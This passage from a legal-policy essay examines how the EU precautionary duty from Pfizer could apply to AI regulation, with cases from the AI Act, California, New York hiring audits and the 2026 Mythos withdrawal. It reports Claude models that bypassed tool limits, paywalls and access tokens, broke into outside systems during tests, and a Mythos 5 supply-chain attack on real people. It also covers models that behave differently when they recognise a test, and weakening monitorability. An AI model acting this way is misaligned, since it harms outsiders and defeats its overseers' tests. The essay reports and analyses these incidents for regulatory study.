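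Vargas and De Gregorio's explanation for the difference is less convincing. They argue that precaution traditionally dealt with physical, measurable hazards, while digital harms such as bias and disinformation are intangible, so EU law judges them by constitutional values rather than science. This argument fits a decision about how much privacy a city may sacrifice for security, but it fits Article 55 poorly, because testers can measure how often a model breaks into a computer system or gets round its own safeguards. Precaution was also never reserved for hazards that scientists could already measure, and Vargas and De Gregorio themselves describe it as a response to the failure of quantification.

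California requires more public disclosure than the EU but gives officials less power. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, within 30 days of any material change to it, a justification for the change. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No Californian official approves a model or decides how much risk is acceptable. Developers must investigate risks and explain how they manage them, but the state largely leaves readers to judge those explanations.

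### How much risk may remain

In *Pfizer* the acceptable level of risk was a political choice, but under Article 9 a company makes that choice first. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the most developed account of how the company should choose. It borrows the rule from safety engineering that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Engineers who follow this rule sort risks into three bands. They rule out intolerable risks, leave trivial ones alone, and reduce those in between until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Teichmann reads the bans in Article 5 as covering the intolerable risks and the high-risk rules as covering the middle band.

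The standard rises over time, because providers have to take account of the state of the art. If engineers discover how to remove a bias that was once unavoidable, a provider who leaves it in place can no longer call it acceptable. Teichmann's example is an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid but could still cause a blackout under a very rare condition. The provider has failed to meet the standard if operators of similar systems elsewhere have solved the problem, but may argue that the risk is acceptable for as long as nobody knows how to solve it.

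That last step needs more support than he gives it. A risk that nobody can reduce may still be too large, and Teichmann writes elsewhere that a system should stay off the market if the best available measures leave an unacceptable risk. A provider can use practicability to judge when it has done enough work on a system, but someone still has to decide whether the system should be used at all. Under the AI Act, the provider and the private European bodies that write technical standards will make much of that decision, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply.

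Amodio objects to this delegation and to the assumption behind it. In her view, the Act acknowledges that AI is changeable and unpredictable but regulates it through risk categories and certificates suited to a product whose properties engineers can know and control. She distinguishes risks, which analysts can assign probabilities, from effects they can foresee but not quantify, and from harms nobody has thought of. Article 9 is designed for the first kind. It covers only systems the law already classes as high-risk, so it doesn't apply to an unlisted tool that becomes dangerous through misuse. The provider also looks only for "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, which leaves out the unforeseen harms that precaution is meant to address. Industry has more money and technical staff than civil society groups, which gives it an advantage in the committees that will write the standards.

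The criticism is strongest for high-risk systems, although even Article 9 requires providers to search data from actual use for further risks. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because adversarial testing, incident reports and alerts from the scientific panel can reveal dangers that nobody had listed. Amodio would add "extended peer communities", in which affected people and experts from other disciplines would help to judge the evidence. That would bring the Act closer to the open process of the Wingspread statement than to *Pfizer*.

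### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By October 2026 the US administration had not published the framework for its new system for vetting advanced models, and nobody outside the system could confirm basic facts about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as open questions which models the system covers, who has access to its rules and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The act on 12 June that gave this "voluntary" system its force is a good test of what the *Pfizer* duty would demand. EU law did not govern that act, so a failure on any point below is not a breach of law.

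In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models, which stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. A letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

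The first requirement in *Pfizer* is evidence that goes beyond conjecture. The company's own announcement was some evidence of dangerous ability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the immediate cause was "apparently" an account from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. A working jailbreak would probably have been enough. Like the rat study, it would have shown a route to harm without showing that anyone had been harmed. But the word "apparently" matters, because outsiders had to guess at the trigger.

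The duty next requires expert assessment, but the department acted before the government's own method was ready. The executive order called for a classified process to benchmark models' hacking abilities, and officials had until 1 August to define which models it covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer found no formal testing behind the decision. Urgency could excuse the lack of an assessment only if other reliable scientific material took its place, and none of these accounts mentions any that the government published.

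The department wrote to Anthropic, but critics cite no public statement of reasons that outsiders could check against the evidence. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, says the administration controls model releases in "near-total secrecy". The think tank, a political opponent of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but complains that nobody can tell. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract, and Transformer could not say whether safety or hostility to the company motivated the order. Published reasons would have helped to distinguish the two motives, which is one of their main uses in EU law, where a court can annul an act for misuse of powers.

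The department also did not explain what level of risk it would accept. The models returned with extra safeguards, so officials evidently thought the remaining risk was acceptable, but other developers could not prepare without knowing what that level was. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited the release at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch.

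The order was proportionate in some respects but not in others. It lasted 19 days and ended when the company strengthened its safeguards, so it was more provisional than the ban on virginiamycin. But nationality is a poor measure of danger, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order also took the models away from users it was not aimed at, while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Demanding better safeguards by a short deadline might have achieved the same result with less disruption, though officials may have had secret grounds to think otherwise.

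The choice of legal instrument made these gaps harder to examine. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An essay for the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that the export rules cover access to a model's future answers, and notes that in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

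If the Commission had wanted the same models off the EU market, the AI Act would have given it a different route from August 2026. It could evaluate the models, request further safeguards if it had a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and ask for a restriction or withdrawal where necessary. It would have to give reasons for a binding decision, and Anthropic could challenge them in the General Court. The Commission could still keep the details of a jailbreak confidential, because publishing them would help attackers.

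## Where the duty fails or falls short for AI

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers tools that score or rank job applicants. Every year, an employer that uses one must have an independent auditor compare its results by race and sex. The employer must also post the audit report online and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't forbid using a biased tool, so it comes close to a pure duty to investigate and disclose. Lawmakers expected employers to move towards fairer tools because the results would be public and applicants could go elsewhere.

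Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how employers had responded to New York City's Local Law 144 in the autumn of 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

Despite these low numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one company but not another that rents the same software, and each company decides for itself whether it is covered. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance",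 because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent by email.

The audits that employers did publish looked suspiciously good. Under an American rule of thumb, a tool deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group. Only nine of 386 published ratios fell below that threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish the results. Withholding a bad audit may have been in those clients' financial interest. The fine for not publishing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more, and the audit would be evidence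 in it.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, whereas the city's agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, so the students' figures from the law's first months may not hold in future.

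A defender of procedural precaution can reply that the duty had force in *Pfizer* because a public authority had to make a decision and justify it, and a court could annul it. New York left this out, since no official there decides anything based on an audit. The rules also let auditors choose how they get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

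The reply is sound, but the AI Act has a similar loophole. Under Article 6, the provider of a tool on the high-risk list can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that the tool poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The provider must document that conclusion, so an authority can check it. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile individuals, so most hiring tools should remain subject to the high-risk duties.

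Outside review of the most advanced models has also been thin. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause serious harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers, who work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw only the company's own report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They had also given Anthropic the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions and expect better terms in future. But because Anthropic could have suppressed the review, the reviewers were not independent in the sense that *Pfizer* required.

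### Is loss of control still hypothetical?

Under *Pfizer*, an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. That threshold could exclude the gravest danger, that an AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, because nobody has observed this happen. After the first case, it may be too late to regulate. In 2024, opponents of a Californian AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed, argued that the danger was imaginary. The Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*).

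Since then, developers and governments have recorded real failures on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds involving the company's model Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact.

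Anthropic considers four earlier incidents much more serious. In those, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had misconfigured the test and Claude was online.

A British case makes that mistake a weaker excuse for the behaviour. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned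 that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

This is good evidence of misbehaviour, but not of catastrophe. To cause a disaster, a model that bypasses a paywall would also need dangerous abilities, a lasting tendency to misuse them, and a way past the people and software monitoring it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats these as separate claims. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low and considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe and pervasive undetected misalignment. If they did, however, it considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company's reassurance therefore depends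 heavily on the absence of such misalignment. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

The rat study in *Pfizer* established only one link in the chain from a feed additive to an untreatable patient, but the Council could act on it, partly because resistance is virtually irreversible. The incidents of 2026 also establish one link, by showing that capable models sometimes break out of the limits set for them and act against outsiders. Loss of control is irreversible almost by definition. On that reasoning, the risk is no longer purely hypothetical, and an authority could require testing, monitoring or limits on what models may do unsupervised. The analogy is weak at the later links, which remain conjecture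 in the AI case, whereas doctors in 1998 already knew what resistant infections did to patients. A general ban on advanced models would need much more support than these incidents provide.

### Tests that models recognise

An AI model might behave better during a test if it recognises that it is being tested. This problem does not arise with bacteria, and it differs from the doubt about whether the results of experiments on rats hold for humans.

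Recognising a test does no harm if the model would have acted the same way anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, distinguishes whether a model recognises a test from whether this changes its behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 35% for Mythos 5.1, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema found almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a regulator knows that the results are unreliable but not how far to discount them.

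Good test results are less reliable than bad ones, since a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. A model that attacks someone during a test has shown that it can and sometimes will do so. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Regulators have reason to act when a model fails a test, but only weak reason to relax when it passes.

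The duty to use the best available evidence still applies, but the authority has to show how good that evidence is. In the titanium dioxide case, the EU courts annulled a classification because experts had left a relevant factor out of their calculation. An authority could face the same complaint if it cleared a model on its test scores without asking whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

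It would also need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as records of real use, though these have gaps too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which a first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring if Claude is a reliable judge of other Claude models.

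### Evidence that arrives late

SCAN, the committee that advised on virginiamycin, wanted to wait for data on an additive that had been on sale for decades and was not changing, whereas AI models change within months. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October, seven weeks after Anthropic published the system card for a newer model. By mid-November, cheema was criticising the system card for the model after that.

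Delay is usually defensible because knowledge improves with time, but some knowledge about AI may get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable, such as whether its written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An authority that waits for better evidence may therefore become less able to collect it.

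Under *Pfizer*, authorities can act provisionally on an urgent risk before they finish assessing it, but this is an exception. If every new model counts as an emergency, they will rarely have to complete an assessment. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June also showed that a hasty decision can come with little explanation. Authorities would do better to collect evidence continuously, before they need it.

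Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest defence of this idea in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof for regulation leads to the neglect of whole classes of risk. They add that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce the missing evidence, and propose rules such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

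Such rules need much less justification than a ban because less is lost if the danger turns out to be small. They also remove the circular requirement that someone else prove the harm before a company can be made to investigate it. But research can become a way to postpone a decision, as the tobacco industry also showed. A regulator can reduce this risk by announcing in advance which findings would lead to which measures.

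### From deliberating to acting

An authority may investigate thoroughly, publish its reasons and still do nothing. In the paraquat case the judges could annul an approval, but a general-purpose AI model doesn't need approval, so there is none to annul. Anyone who sued the Commission for failing to restrict a model would have to show that the law required the Commission to act, rather than merely allowing it to.

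Druzin and colleagues look for that obligation in international law. Their argument has four steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the risk is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers existential risks of every kind.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them, and precaution extends this duty to uncertain threats.
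4. States must therefore regulate AI now to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first step is too easy to meet, since almost any disaster has a probability above zero. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. The recent incidents would support the step better, because a court could learn from the survey what researchers fear but not how such a catastrophe would happen.

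Lawyers dispute the second step. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the debate over the principle's legal contours, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had become a general principle of international law. The extension to AI is easier to accept, because a principle that protects the environment partly for people's sake should also cover direct threats to people.

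The third step of Druzin and colleagues' argument is the strongest, because human rights law already imposes duties to protect life. But that law normally lets states choose the means, so even if the argument succeeds, it requires governments to do something without determining what. A state that only required incident reports and a state that banned the training of advanced models could both claim to have complied. Druzin and colleagues also object that existing rules ignore existential risk. This is now only partly true in the EU, where companies that sign the Code of Practice must examine loss of human control.

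### The cost of each mistake

Signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions on noisy evidence, offers a way to choose. Suppose that a technology is either harmful or harmless and that a regulator has an imperfect test. The regulator can wrongly block a harmless technology or wrongly allow a harmful one. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, it should block whenever

L > [P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)] × [cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing].

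L is how many times more likely the test result is if the technology is harmful than if it is harmless. Each cost is the extra loss compared with the right decision in the same circumstances, so it includes lost benefits and any new dangers that the precaution creates. The table assumes a 1% chance that the technology is harmful and a weak test on which the average scores of harmful and harmless technologies are one standard deviation apart.

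| Cost of wrongly allowing, as a multiple of the cost of wrongly blocking | Block if L exceeds | Harmful technologies blocked | Harmless technologies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.002% | Almost none |
| 99 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | Almost all | 99.998% |

In the bottom row, the regulator blocks almost regardless of the test result, so it has no reason to wait for better science. This is close to the Rio version of precaution, and it follows from comparing ordinary expected losses, without maximin. In the top row, the regulator allows almost everything, as supporters of a rival "innovation principle" want. The two principles conflict only if someone treats one of the losses as infinite. Treating extinction as an infinite loss would justify blocking any technology with the slightest chance of causing it, and the first step of Druzin and colleagues' argument comes close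 to this.

The costs also depend on the particular measure. Mistakenly halting all advanced AI development would be very expensive, but mistakenly requiring a month of outside testing would not, so the same evidence may justify the testing and not the halt. Among the measures that pass, the regulator should choose the one with the greatest net benefit, which makes doing nothing an identifiable mistake.

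The formula is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows the probability or cost of a catastrophe well enough to say which row applies, and the rows range from near-total permission to near-total prohibition. Distrust makes this worse. If people give the scientific evidence no weight, each group falls back on its own view of the costs, and the groups divide along those lines. An authority using the formula would still have to investigate the probability and cost and defend its estimates in public, so it needs the procedural duty as well.

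Regulators can also change how much harm a wrong decision would do. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision on a small scale and for a limited time, often six months. The small scale limits the damage if the product is harmful, which keeps the decision near the middle of the table, where evidence matters most, while the regulator learns. Britain's medicines regulator has run a sandbox called AI Airlock since 2024 for medical AI intended for the National Health Service. The AI Act requires every member state to provide at least one sandbox.

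Small-scale trials suit a diagnostic tool better than the general-purpose model underneath it. A trial in one hospital reveals little about how the model will behave in its many other uses. A trial also limits damage only if containment holds, and containment failed in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests because of a configuration error. The nearest equivalent for a whole model is staged release. Anthropic, for example, limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, but it supervises this trial itself and decides when to widen access.
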